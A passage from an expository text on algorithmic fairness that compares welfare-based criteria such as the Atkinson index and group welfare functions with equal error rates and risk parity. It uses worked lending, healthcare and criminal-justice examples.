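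At ε = 0, the function is the utilitarian sum of benefits. At ε = 1, it ranks distributions by the product of everyone's benefits, which economists call Nash welfare. As ε grows towards infinity, it approaches maximin, which ranks distributions by the benefit of the worst-off person. Engineers call this family of functions alpha fairness and use the ε = 1 case to allocate bandwidth and set the timing of traffic signals. Their alpha is ε, whereas Heidari and colleagues use alpha for 1 − ε, so a high alpha means strong inequality aversion in the engineering literature but weak inequality aversion in Heidari and colleagues' work.

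Chen and Hooker explain ε as a rate of exchange. If Ann has k times Ben's benefit, a small gain for Ben makes up for a loss to Ann that is k^ε times as large. When Ann has twice as much as Ben, this factor is 1.4 at ε = 0.5, 2 at ε = 1 and 4 at ε = 2. Chen and Hooker see no obvious way to decide which rate is right for a given application. But it is easier for stakeholders to discuss a question such as "how much may Ann lose so that Ben gains one unit?" than to choose an exponent.

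Some theorists have tried to derive ε = 1 from the mathematics of bargaining, but Chen and Hooker doubt that a derivation of this kind makes it fair. Nash's axioms require the ranking of outcomes to stay the same when each person's benefit is rescaled by a different factor, which rules out the comparisons between people that fairness depends on. Rational bargaining can also lead to an unfair outcome if it starts from an unfair position.

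They also point out an anomaly at ε = 1 and above, where perfect equality can be no better than extreme inequality. At ε = 1, for example, benefits of (1, 1) are just as good as (0.01, 100). The anomaly disappears below 1, but I would not call lower values safer for the poor: at ε = 0.5, (1, 1) is just as good as (0, 4), which leaves one person with nothing. At ε = 2, if one person's benefit fell from 1 to 0.5, no gain to the other could make up for it.

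### The equally distributed equivalent

A sum of square roots or logarithms means little to most people. The equally distributed equivalent from the Atkinson index turns such a sum back into an equal amount of benefit for everyone:

$$e=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}=\mu\,(1-A_\varepsilon).$$

Here μ is the average benefit and A is the Atkinson index. For model D at ε = 0.5, the average of the five square roots is 0.996, and squaring it gives 0.992. The four models compare as follows, with B giving people 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2, and C giving everyone 1:

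| Model | Average | Atkinson index, ε = 0.5 | Equivalent, ε = 0.5 | Equivalent, ε = 2 | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 0.78 |
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.023 | 0.782 | 0.729 | 0.5 |

By the Atkinson index, the loss from inequality under D is 0.8 per cent of the average benefit. A has no such loss, but its average benefit is 20 per cent lower than D's. A ranks above D only when ε exceeds about 65. At that level, a small gain for the person with 0.78 would justify a loss roughly 10,000 times as large to the person with 0.9.

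When two distributions have the same average, the one with the lower Atkinson index has the higher equivalent, so welfare and inequality rank them the same way. The two classifiers for the ten people have the same average benefit, and their equivalents at ε = 0.5 are 0.78 for C1 and 0.68 for C2. Heidari and colleagues also compared five types of model on the COMPAS data, with ε = 0.2, and found that welfare and the Atkinson index ranked them in the same order. The models' average benefits were fairly close, between 0.89 and 0.97, which made this agreement more likely.

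Welfare is also an incomplete measure, because it counts only the people subject to the decisions. If the bank approved all ten applicants, the equivalent would rise to 1.46, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor, but the bank would lend to five people who default. Heidari and colleagues therefore use welfare as a constraint, minimising prediction errors while keeping welfare above a chosen level.

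### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Heidari and colleagues argue for such a function by appealing to the veil of ignorance. Someone behind the veil chooses between A and D knowing that they will be one of the five people, but not which one. A guarantees them 0.8, while D gives them a four in five chance of at least 0.9 and otherwise 0.78, so most people would choose D.

The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend utilitarianism, arguing that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average utility. Rawls concluded instead that people behind the veil would protect the worst-off. Liang and Lu present the two positions as the ends of a scale of risk aversion. Someone indifferent to risk cares only about the average, and someone infinitely averse to it cares only about the worst outcome. People in between prefer (2, 2) to (1, 3) but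 will accept some inequality for a higher average.

This connection simplifies Rawls a great deal. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that Rawls put basic liberties and fair access to positions ahead of any concern for the worst-off. Machine-learning versions generally assume that society already meets those conditions. People behind Rawls's veil also don't know their own ideas of a good life, whereas someone comparing A with D must already know how to measure benefit. Even being in the data reveals something about a person, such as that they are applying for a high-interest loan or have been in prison.

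It is also unclear whether the veil should hide a person's whole identity or only their group. Rigobon thinks the individual version is closer to Rawls, because a person who knows how each group fares and is ignorant only of their own group faces less uncertainty. Hertweck and colleagues point out that Rawls illustrated his principle with the average expectations of social classes, which favours the group version.

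A more basic difficulty is that a person's attitude to risk may differ from their attitude to inequality. A keen gambler behind the veil of ignorance would choose an ε near 0, but that choice reflects the gambler's tastes and gives the people who end up with the worst outcomes no reason to think their treatment fair.

### Welfare between groups

Hertweck and colleagues give an example of two situations that no individual welfare function can distinguish. In both, six people earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. Members of groups A and B alternate along the scale in the first situation, while the three lowest earners all belong to group B in the second. Welfare is the same in both because the function doesn't depend on who gets which benefit.

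Liang and Lu's group-level function deals with this by averaging within each group first:

$$W_{\text{group}}=\sum_g p_g\,\varphi(\mu_g).$$

Here p is a group's share of the population, μ its average benefit, and φ an increasing, concave function such as the square root. Behind this veil, people are averse to the risk of being in a badly treated group. With the square root, the equivalent wage is €34.80 when the groups alternate and €33.30 when group B is at the bottom.

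The function also implies a measure of inequality between groups:

$$h=\varphi\Big(\sum_g p_g\mu_g\Big)-\sum_g p_g\,\varphi(\mu_g).$$

This is the welfare that would result if every group received the overall average, minus the actual welfare. It is zero when the group averages are equal, and it is never negative because φ is concave. For small gaps it is roughly proportional to the variance between group averages, so it behaves much like the between-group part of GE₂. With the square root, h is 0.006 for C1 and zero for C2.

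Group-level welfare therefore favours C2, whereas individual welfare favours C1. Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, offer a way to combine the two. They first find the equally distributed equivalent inside each group, using one level of inequality aversion, and then combine the groups' equivalents using a second level that is at least as high. If the first level is zero, only inequality between groups counts. If the two levels are equal, the result is ordinary individual welfare. Their formula treats groups as equal in size. Weighting the groups by size instead gives these equivalents for the ten people:

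| Aversion within groups | Aversion between groups | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.987 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.924 | 0.955 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.679 |

When the aversion to inequality between groups is 0.5, an aversion of only 0.1 to inequality within groups is enough to put C1 ahead. Most of the inequality is within groups, so even a small aversion to it outweighs the gap between groups. An auditor who wants group differences to decide the ranking has to set the between-group aversion much higher than the within-group aversion.

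### Four rules for groups

Instead of a smooth welfare function, a regulator may want a simple rule about group averages. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* sets out four: strict equality, maximin, priority to the worse-off, and a guaranteed minimum. Suppose a bank can choose among four lending policies, and the Blues and Greens are equally numerous:

| Policy | Blues' average | Greens' average | Sum | Sum with the worse-off group counted twice |
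|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Strict equality selects policy 1, although both groups do better under policies 2 and 3. Maximin selects policy 2, which has the highest average for the worse-off group. It would do so even if policy 2 gave the Greens only a thousandth of a unit more than policy 3 and brought the Blues down to the Greens' level.

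Priority to the worse-off means maximising a weighted sum in which the worse-off group has the larger weight. With a weight of 2, the bank would choose policy 3. With a weight below about 1.3 it would choose policy 4, and with a weight above 4 it would choose policy 2. This rule is the most flexible of the four, but whoever uses it has to justify the weight.

A guaranteed minimum of 0.55 allows policies 2 and 3, and other considerations, such as profit, can decide between them. A guaranteed minimum makes most sense where the threshold has real significance. Hertweck and colleagues imagine ten people who each need five units of food to survive, with only 40 units available. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, while giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Maximin applied to units of food would also choose equal shares, since they give the worst-off person the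 most. When a minimum is set for a group's average benefit, many members can still fall below it, so the share of each group above the threshold is worth checking too.

The rules also differ in what an auditor needs to know. Hertweck and colleagues observe that an auditor can check equality or a guaranteed minimum from the actual outcomes. Checking maximin or priority requires knowing the alternatives, because a bank satisfies these rules only if no other available policy would have done better, and an outside auditor rarely has that information.

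Mittelstadt and colleagues favour guaranteeing every group a minimum rate, such as a minimum rate of approval or of detected cancers. Lowering a better-off group's rate never helps meet this minimum, so there is no incentive to level down. When they raised the minimum rate of favourable predictions on the Adult data, women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. But higher rates are an improvement only if the decisions benefit the people who receive them. In Liu and colleagues' lending simulation, extra approvals could lower borrowers' credit scores.

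*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* also suggests combining equality with a floor for each group, set at what the group would get without any fairness requirement. This rules out levelling down, but it protects whatever advantage a group already has. If the bank would choose policy 4 without the requirement, the Blues' floor is 1.6, and no other policy is allowed.

### How egalitarians reply

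Most egalitarians are pluralists who value both equality and welfare, as Mittelstadt and colleagues explain. A pluralist can say that A is better than D in one respect, because it is more equal, and still choose D. According to Hertweck and colleagues, the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as the best account of justice even when it means levelling down, but they are describing justice before any compromise with other values.

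Critics answer that A is not better than D in any respect if nobody benefits from its greater equality. This assumes that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The assumption is plausible, but egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself already reject it, so the objection is unlikely to persuade them. Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen argue instead that a proper principle of equality already favours outcomes in which everyone is better off, so preferring C to A is part of valuing equality.

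Equality may also be worth some loss because of its effects. Large inequalities can make the well-off arrogant and the badly off servile, and can make it harder for people to deal with each other as equals. A benefit function that records only loans or days in jail leaves out these effects. Taking them into account doesn't always favour levelling down, however. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This left Black and white residents equally without public pools, but it made the city's contempt for its Black residents even plainer.

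Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast this with Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. The county intended the measure as a temporary step to speed up equal treatment, and many gay and lesbian residents supported it. A developer could likewise hold back a model that works well for only one group until it works for the others. This is easier to justify for a film recommender than for cancer screening, where the delay would lead to missed diagnoses.

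## Comparison with equal error rates

Error-rate parity and equal benefit are the same condition for some benefit values and comparison groups. The table of benefit values showed this for each criterion separately. In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah prove it using two conditions from the economics of dividing goods. Group equitability, which is the same as equal benefit, requires the average benefit to be the same in every group. Group envy-freeness requires the members of each group to value their own outcomes, on average, at least as highly as the other group's outcomes.

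The two conditions differ when people want different things. Suppose an advertising platform shows a nursing job to both Ann and Ben, and only Ben wants to be a nurse. Ann has no reason to envy Ben, since they see the same advert, but only Ben benefits from it. Most loan applicants want the same thing, which is approval. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, both conditions reduce to demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, depending on whom the comparison covers.

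### Envy before and after the decision

*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) derives equal error rates from the absence of envy between groups. In its model, people know how the algorithm works and choose how to behave, for instance whether to manage their money carefully. The algorithm then decides based on an imperfect signal of that behaviour. An algorithm is envy-free if nobody, before the decision, would expect to do better as a member of another group. If careful Blues have a 90 per cent chance of a loan and careful Greens only 80 per cent, a careful Green would rather be a Blue. Group membership matters in this model only because it changes the chance of approval for a given behaviour, so an algorithm is envy-free exactly when it satisfies equalised odds. This equivalence holds only if both groups value the outcomes in the same way and there are just two possible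 decisions.

Patty and Penn also consider whether someone who has received a decision would gain from belonging to the other group. Suppose landlords treat a loan approval as a sign of reliability, and approved Greens repay less often than approved Blues. An approved Green would then gain from being a Blue, because approval is a stronger sign of reliability for Blues. An algorithm is prejudice-free if nobody would gain in this way. If both groups care equally about what others infer from the decision, this condition is the same as predictive parity, which Patty and Penn apply to refused people as well as approved ones.

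When base rates differ between groups, an algorithm cannot give them both equal error rates and equally accurate approvals, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Suppose 70 of 100 Blues would repay a loan and 50 of 100 Greens would. In each group, a bank approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default. It approves 62 Blues, of whom 56 repay (90 per cent), and 50 Greens, of whom 40 repay (80 per cent). The error rates are equal, but an approval is weaker evidence that a Green will repay.

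The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled low-risk defendants as high-risk more often if they were Black than if they were white. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups. In Patty and Penn's terms, ProPublica was objecting to envy before the decision, and Northpointe was denying prejudice after it. Envy and prejudice both concern people's welfare, so looking at welfare instead of statistics does not by itself settle the dispute.

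### Equal error rates can mean unequal benefits

The equivalences above depend on the benefit values. Among the ten people, C1 satisfies demographic parity but not equal individual benefit, and C2 does the reverse. C2 also fails equal opportunity, because it approves none of the deserving people in groups 1 and 2 but two of the three in group 3.

We can work out when the individual benefit and equalised odds agree. Write π for a group's base rate, and FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates. The group's average benefit is

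$$\mu_g = 1+\text{FPR}-\pi_g\,(\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}).$$

If error rates are equal across groups, average benefits can differ only because the base rates differ. In the example of the 200 applicants, both error rates are 20 per cent in each group, but the Blues average 0.92 and the Greens average 1. More of the Blues deserve a loan, so more of them can be wrongly refused and fewer can be wrongly approved. Equalised odds and equal individual benefit are compatible only if the base rates are equal or the algorithm makes no mistakes.

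The Blues do better under other benefit functions. If every approval counts as 1, the Blues average 0.62 and the Greens 0.50. If we count changes in credit scores as in Liu and colleagues' lending simulation, the Blues gain 33 points per applicant and the Greens 15. So a bank that reports equal error rates has not shown which group benefits more, or by how much.

A defender of equalised odds could reply that the Greens' lead in individual benefit is spurious because it comes partly from undeserved approvals, to which nobody has a claim. That reply is convincing if the label records who deserves a loan. But it does not apply to the difference in credit scores, which is a real difference in what happens to the two groups.

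### Treating patients by group

Liang and Lu give an example in which the two approaches recommend incompatible decisions. A population has two groups of equal size. In the high-need group, 90 per cent of people need a treatment, and in the low-need group, 10 per cent do. Doctors know only which group a patient belongs to. A patient's benefit is 1 if the decision matches the need and 0 otherwise.

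Since doctors can't tell sick patients from healthy ones within a group, both have the same chance of treatment. Equalised odds then requires that chance to be the same in the two groups as well:

| Rule | Average benefit, high-need group | Average benefit, low-need group | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only the high-need group | 0.9 | 0.9 | no |
| Treat everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| Treat nobody | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes |
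| Toss a coin for each patient | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

Any rule that satisfies equalised odds gives an average benefit of 0.5 across the population. Among these rules, only the coin toss also gives the groups equal benefits, and it gets half of all decisions wrong. Treating only the high-need group gives both groups an average benefit of 0.9, but it violates equalised odds as badly as possible, because every sick patient in one group gets treatment and no sick patient in the other does. A relaxed version of equalised odds would permit this rule only if it allowed a gap of 100 percentage points.

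Caring more about equality between the groups makes the conflict worse. With a square-root welfare function, treating everyone has an equally distributed equivalent of 0.4, below its average of 0.5 because the benefits are unequal. The rule that treats only the high-need group stays at 0.9 at any level of inequality aversion.

The example assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If leaving a sick patient untreated is more than nine times as bad as treating a healthy one, treatment is worthwhile even in the low-need group. The best policy is then to treat everyone, which satisfies equalised odds. A ratio above nine is realistic for a serious disease with a cheap and safe treatment.

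Liang and Lu also compare a designer who maximises some measure of accuracy subject to one of four constraints (demographic parity, equalised odds, equal false negative rates or equal false positive rates) with a designer who maximises a group-level welfare function. They prove that for every such pair, there is some population in which the two designers choose differently. The proof generalises the medical example. If the designers can see only group membership and the groups' needs differ enough, welfare is highest when each group gets a different decision, but all four constraints require the same chance of treatment for both.

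The designers can still agree about some populations. If 90 per cent of both groups needed treatment, treating everyone would maximise welfare and satisfy equalised odds. The theorem also excludes benefit functions under which everyone prefers the same decision, such as the individual benefit, where approval always adds 1. A designer who maximised that benefit and ignored the bank's losses would approve every applicant, which also satisfies equalised odds. The theorem does apply to credit scores, because a borrower who will default is better off being refused.

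Liang and Lu conclude that parity constraints may be sound but need a justification other than the veil of ignorance. The theorem does not show how often the two approaches conflict in practice.

### When maximising welfare produces parity

Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, look at the question from the other direction. They suppose that someone must fill a fixed number of places so as to maximise social welfare at a given inequality aversion ε, and ask when the result happens to satisfy a parity criterion. (Their "equalized odds" is equal opportunity.)

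Let v be a person's welfare if refused and w the person's expected welfare if selected. Social welfare is a sum over individuals, so selecting this person adds

$$\Delta=\frac{w^{1-\varepsilon}-v^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}\quad(\varepsilon\neq 1),\qquad \Delta=\ln w-\ln v\quad(\varepsilon=1).$$

The best policy is to rank everyone by Δ and select from the top until the places run out. Suppose selection would raise a Blue applicant's welfare from 4 to 6 and a Green applicant's from 1 to 2. At ε = 0, the Blue applicant ranks first, with a gain of 2 compared with 1. At ε = 1, only proportional gains matter, so the Green applicant ranks first, because selection would double their welfare and raise the Blue applicant's by half.

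Chen and colleagues apply this rule to an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Everyone in the disadvantaged group starts from the same lower level of welfare, and the gains from selection are spread evenly over a range. They consider three scenarios:

| Scenario | Gains in the advantaged group | Gains in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Job interviews, where disadvantaged candidates are less likely to get the job | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1 |
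| 2. University admission, where some disadvantaged students gain more than anyone else | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 3. Mortgages, where some disadvantaged borrowers would default and face eviction | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |

If 60 per cent of all candidates get a job interview, maximising welfare produces demographic parity at ε = 0.833. With a higher ε, disadvantaged candidates should be more likely to get an interview than advantaged ones. For university admission, parity requires a lower ε, because the disadvantaged students with the largest gains would get places even if the university maximised total welfare. Demographic parity is therefore a fairly modest form of redistribution in both scenarios.

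The mortgage scenario is different because a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with a loan. However high ε is, a policy that maximises welfare avoids selecting them whenever it can. If the bank must approve 80 per cent of all applicants, it can do so without harming anyone, but only by approving the advantaged group at a higher rate, so no value of ε leads to demographic parity.

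For equal opportunity and predictive parity, Chen and colleagues suppose that 65 per cent of the advantaged group and 50 per cent of the disadvantaged group are qualified, or 60 per cent of everyone. The results depend on how many places there are:

| Share selected | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, well below the share qualified | A real constraint, usually met at a lower ε than demographic parity | Almost automatic, since nearly everyone selected is qualified |
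| 60%, equal to the share qualified | Met only by selecting exactly the qualified people | Met only by selecting exactly the qualified people |
| 80%, well above the share qualified | Almost automatic, since nearly every qualified person gets a place | A real constraint |

When 25 per cent of people get a place, demographic parity means selecting 25 per cent of each group. Under equal opportunity, selection is in proportion to the numbers qualified, so about 27 per cent of the advantaged group and 21 per cent of the disadvantaged group get a place. A lower inequality aversion is enough to produce equal opportunity because it gives the disadvantaged group fewer places than demographic parity does.

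Chen and colleagues conclude that predictive parity is rarely a useful standard of fairness, though parole may be an exception. If parole boards apply stricter standards to one group, its released members will reoffend less often than other released prisoners, and unequal predictive rates will reveal the stricter standards.

These results are more informative about demographic parity than about error rates. In the model, qualified people always gain more than unqualified people in the same group, and the decision maker knows exactly how much each person would gain. Mistakes therefore come only from having too many or too few places, or from how the places are divided between the groups. Most of a real bank's mistakes come from failing to predict who will repay, which the model leaves out. Calling demographic parity modest also assumes that ε = 1 is a reasonable benchmark, and Chen and Hooker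 doubted the bargaining arguments for that value in their earlier guide.

### A stricter constraint can help nobody

Developers usually allow a disparity up to some tolerance t rather than impose exact parity. A smaller t means a stricter constraint. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that tightening the constraint may help neither group, nor the bank.

They study a support vector machine, which separates approvals from refusals with a straight boundary and penalises applicants who are on the wrong side of it or too close to it. The parity constraint limits how strongly group membership is related to an applicant's distance from the boundary. A group's welfare is the share of its members who get approval, and the decision-maker wants the total penalty to be low. The proof has four steps:

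1. A smaller t leaves fewer boundaries to choose from, so the lowest achievable penalty cannot fall. The decision-maker is never better off.
2. The solution gives each applicant a weight, which divides applicants into three sets. The weight is zero for clearly correct decisions, at its maximum for mistakes, and usually somewhere in between for borderline cases.
3. As t falls, the weights of borderline applicants change in straight lines and all other weights stay fixed. Until some applicant moves from one set to another, nobody's decision changes. A small enough tightening therefore raises the penalty without giving anyone an approval.
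4. Eventually t reaches a breakpoint, where an applicant changes sets. If someone who would repay moves from borderline to mistake, that person loses an approval. If someone who would default moves from mistake to borderline, a wrong approval becomes a correct refusal. In both cases one group loses an approval, the other group's approvals stay the same, and the decision-maker is worse off.

Anyone who always prefers a smaller t will therefore sometimes choose an outcome that makes someone worse off and no one better off. A single breakpoint of this kind harms only one group. Both groups lose only if several of these breakpoints occur without enough gains between them to offset the harm.

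Hu and Chen found that this happened on the Adult data, where they treated a predicted income above $50,000 as a credit approval. The constraint had no effect when its tolerance, t, was above about 0.175. Below that, tightening it generally gave women more approvals and men fewer, but neither group's total rose or fell steadily, and over some ranges of t both groups lost approvals. The published version, *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020), suggests that someone concerned with welfare might prefer t = 0.045 to t = 0.015, although the first tolerance is three times as loose.

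The proof's weak point is how it infers decisions from weights. A support vector machine gives the maximum weight to applicants it misclassifies, but also to some it classifies correctly who are too close to the boundary. Hu and Chen count the latter as mistakes, so their approval totals for the Adult data are only approximate. The conclusion of step 3 still holds without the weights, because there are finitely many applicants and a tiny shift of the boundary normally doesn't change any decisions.

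The constraint is also only a stand-in for parity. It limits an average distance from the boundary, so a smaller t does not guarantee a smaller gap in approval rates. Developers often use such stand-ins because exact parity constraints make training much harder, and Hu and Chen argue that their analysis extends to similar stand-ins for other criteria, including equal opportunity. The result is therefore a good reason to be careful with common training methods, but a weaker argument against error-rate parity itself.

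Hu and Chen's algorithm calculates both groups' approvals for every value of t, with roughly as much computation as training one support vector machine. A developer can plot the results and avoid values of t at which both groups lose. Hu and Chen accept that a gap between groups can be objectionable in itself, which is the egalitarian reply to the levelling-down objection. Someone who takes that view could still choose the smaller t, but would know how many approvals each group would lose.

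### One cutoff or several

Enforcing parity usually means using a different cutoff for each group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* shows how this can affect patients, using US health survey data on 18,000 people from 2011 to 2018. Screening for diabetes has drawbacks, such as time off work, and patients can expect to benefit if their risk is above about 1.5 per cent. At that cutoff, doctors would screen 93 per cent of Asian patients, 90 per cent of Hispanic patients, 88 per cent of Black patients and 76 per cent of white patients.

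To equalise these rates without changing the total number of screenings, doctors would screen the 85 per cent of each group at highest risk. The cutoff would fall to about 1 per cent for white patients and rise to about 2.5 per cent for Asian patients. White patients with a risk between 1 and 1.5 per cent would have a test whose benefits to them don't outweigh its drawbacks, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent would miss a test whose benefits do.

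Equalising false negative rates has a similar effect. With the single cutoff of 1.5 per cent, doctors would fail to screen 1.7 per cent of white patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients who have it. Cutoffs of 0.9 per cent for white patients and 2.5 per cent for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7 per cent. But the rates differ under the single cutoff because white patients with diabetes are more likely to have a low estimated risk, not because they face a stricter standard. An error rate depends on how risk is distributed across a group, so it can differ between groups even when every patient faces the same cutoff. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

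The lower cutoff makes patients worse off in expectation, before anyone knows their test results. Doctors would screen one more white patient out of every hundred who have diabetes, and that patient would be glad of it. But patients decide whether to be tested before they know the result, so a policy should also count the burden of screening on people without diabetes. A defender of equal false negative rates could respond that only people who have diabetes should count.

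Ignoring race doesn't solve the problem either, because the model then underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. Nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile screening, and about 9 per cent of white patients would have an unnecessary one.

When money is limited, unequal rates may be harder to defend. In a simulation from the same paper, a court has $10,000 to spend on free rides for 5,000 white and 5,000 Black people with upcoming hearings. Black residents live farther from the courthouse, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more. If the court spends the money to get as many extra people to court as possible, about 30 per cent of the rides go to Black residents and there are 730 extra appearances. Giving them half of the rides results in 710.

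In the diabetes case, equal rates would make some people in both groups worse off while using just as many tests. In the court case, they would mean 20 fewer appearances out of 730 and many more rides for people who live far away, partly because of where different groups live in the city. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* does not treat either allocation of rides as the single correct one. A welfare function that gave some weight to equality between the groups could easily favour the equal split.

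### The case for equal error rates

Error-rate parity's main practical advantage is that it needs no benefit values. Hardt and colleagues showed that a developer can adjust any yes-or-no classifier to satisfy equalised odds using only its decisions, the true labels and group membership. Hossain and colleagues proved that no comparable adjustment exists for equal benefit if people's preferences can vary freely. A developer who doesn't know those preferences can guarantee group equitability only by giving everyone the same lottery, in which every outcome is equally likely. A bank, for example, would have to approve each applicant with a probability of one half.

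Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that a regulator cannot observe how much a loan is worth to each borrower, so the benefit values in a welfare-based rule will always differ somewhat from the true ones. A bank that chooses its own values can also look for a set that makes its algorithm appear fair. It has less room to do this with error rates, because a wrong refusal counts the same no matter who measures it.

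False negative rates and the individual benefit both depend on true labels, which a bank usually lacks for the people it refused. Error rates are therefore not as much easier to audit as they seem, even though an auditor only has to count mistakes. A benefit that depends only on what people receive, such as the size of a loan, needs no labels and is easier to audit than either false negative rates or the individual benefit.

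There is also a moral argument for error-rate parity, which concerns wrongful treatment. Someone wrongly jailed still has a complaint even if others were lucky, but equal benefit lets opposite mistakes cancel, as they do under C2. In Liang and Lu's medical example, a sick patient in the low-need group gets no treatment because most others in the group are healthy. That patient's complaint is not visible in the equal averages of 0.9, but it is under equalised odds, although with so little information the best ways to satisfy that criterion are to treat everyone or hold a lottery.

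Finally, equal error rates give people in different groups the same reason to behave well. Suppose being careful raises a Blue's chance of getting a loan by 60 percentage points, but a Green's by only 40. Greens then have less to gain from being careful, and over time this could create the difference in base rates that seems to justify treating the groups differently. Patty and Penn cite a model by Jung and colleagues (2020) in which an algorithm designed only to minimise crime typically has equal error rates. The argument is strongest where people can change the behaviour that the algorithm predicts. It is weak for diabetes screening, since hardly anyone would change their health to affect their chance of a test.

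### Where each argument holds

Avoiding benefit values does not make error-rate parity neutral, because the criterion still assumes that a mistake costs everyone the same. Ben-Porat and colleagues show how a wrong assumption can hurt the group that a regulator wants to help. Put into whole numbers, their example has 84 Blue and 84 Green applicants, and each group contains three types of 28 people:

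| Type | Blues who would repay | Greens who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 2 | 21 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| 3 | 7 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, so it lends to any type of applicant if more than two thirds of that type would repay. It approves 56 Blues and 28 Greens. If a loan is worth the same to everyone who gets one, the Greens are worse off. But the bank approves all the Greens who would repay and only 42 of the 49 Blues who would, so the Blues are worse off by the standard of equal opportunity.

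If the regulator requires equal opportunity, the bank could comply by approving the remaining 28 Blues, but it would lose 35 units on them. Refusing 4 of the 28 reliable Greens instead would cost it only 4 units. The Greens would then have 24 loans instead of 28, and the Blues would still have 56.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a constraint based on assumed benefits cannot hurt the worse-off group as long as the same group is worse off under both the assumed and the true benefits. To avoid hurting that group, a regulator therefore only needs to be confident about which group benefits less from the current decisions, which is often much easier to establish than exact values. This weakens the objection that welfare-based criteria need information nobody has, though the result doesn't guarantee that the constraint will make the groups' true benefits equal.

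The case for equal error rates is strongest when the label reliably records who is entitled to something and a mistake does similar harm to everyone. A good example is an algorithm that checks whether people meet the legal conditions for a fixed welfare payment. Claimants who meet the conditions have a right to the money, and if they are wrongly refused, paying ineligible members of their group doesn't compensate them.

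The welfare approach is more convincing when a decision can leave its recipient worse off, when the stakes differ between groups, or when nobody knows in advance who will benefit. Examples include loans to people likely to default and screening for low-risk patients. In such cases, equalizing error rates can require decisions that the people affected would have good reason to refuse.

For many decisions, an auditor can combine the two by comparing the average benefit of people with the same true label. This is the conditional form of equal benefit, with Y as the basis of people's claims. Opposite mistakes no longer cancel, and differences in the stakes still count. Among people who deserve approval, C2 gives an average individual benefit of 0 in groups 1 and 2 and 0.67 in group 3, so C2 no longer looks fair. This comparison would not help with diabetes screening, because it would again judge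 the policy by a label that nobody knows when deciding whom to test.

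## Comparison with equal risk

Error-rate parity counts wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. Risk parity combines all of a model's mistakes and requires the average prediction loss to be the same in every group. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness Risk Measures*, treat risk parity as much the same as welfare-based fairness because they interpret "benefit" as negative loss. Whether that interpretation is right depends on what the people affected want from the algorithm.

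### When a smaller loss is a benefit

If each person's benefit is some constant minus the prediction loss, equal benefit and risk parity are the same condition. This definition of benefit is reasonable when people want an accurate prediction. Patients want the right diagnosis whether they are ill or healthy, and phone owners want their phones to recognise them. The loss can also reflect how serious each mistake is, for instance by counting a missed cancer as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

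It describes lending poorly, because people who would default usually want the loan too. Errors by the same technology can also help some people and harm others. A traveller wanted by the police gains if the airport's face recognition fails to identify them, while an innocent traveller whom it mistakes for a suspect may spend a day in custody.

One can still write any benefit as a loss. For the individual benefit b, the loss 2 − b is 2 for a wrong refusal, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong approval. But a model that minimised this loss would approve everybody, so the loss does not measure prediction error.

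The ten people show how far apart the two criteria can be:

| Share of wrong decisions | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| C2 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

C2 gives every group the same average individual benefit, yet it gets every decision about group 1 wrong. Neither classifier satisfies risk parity. C2 comes closer, although it makes more mistakes overall. Its gap between the best and worst groups is 50 percentage points, compared with 75 for C1. Someone who looked only at the worst-off group would prefer C1, because its highest group risk is 75 per cent and C2's is 100.

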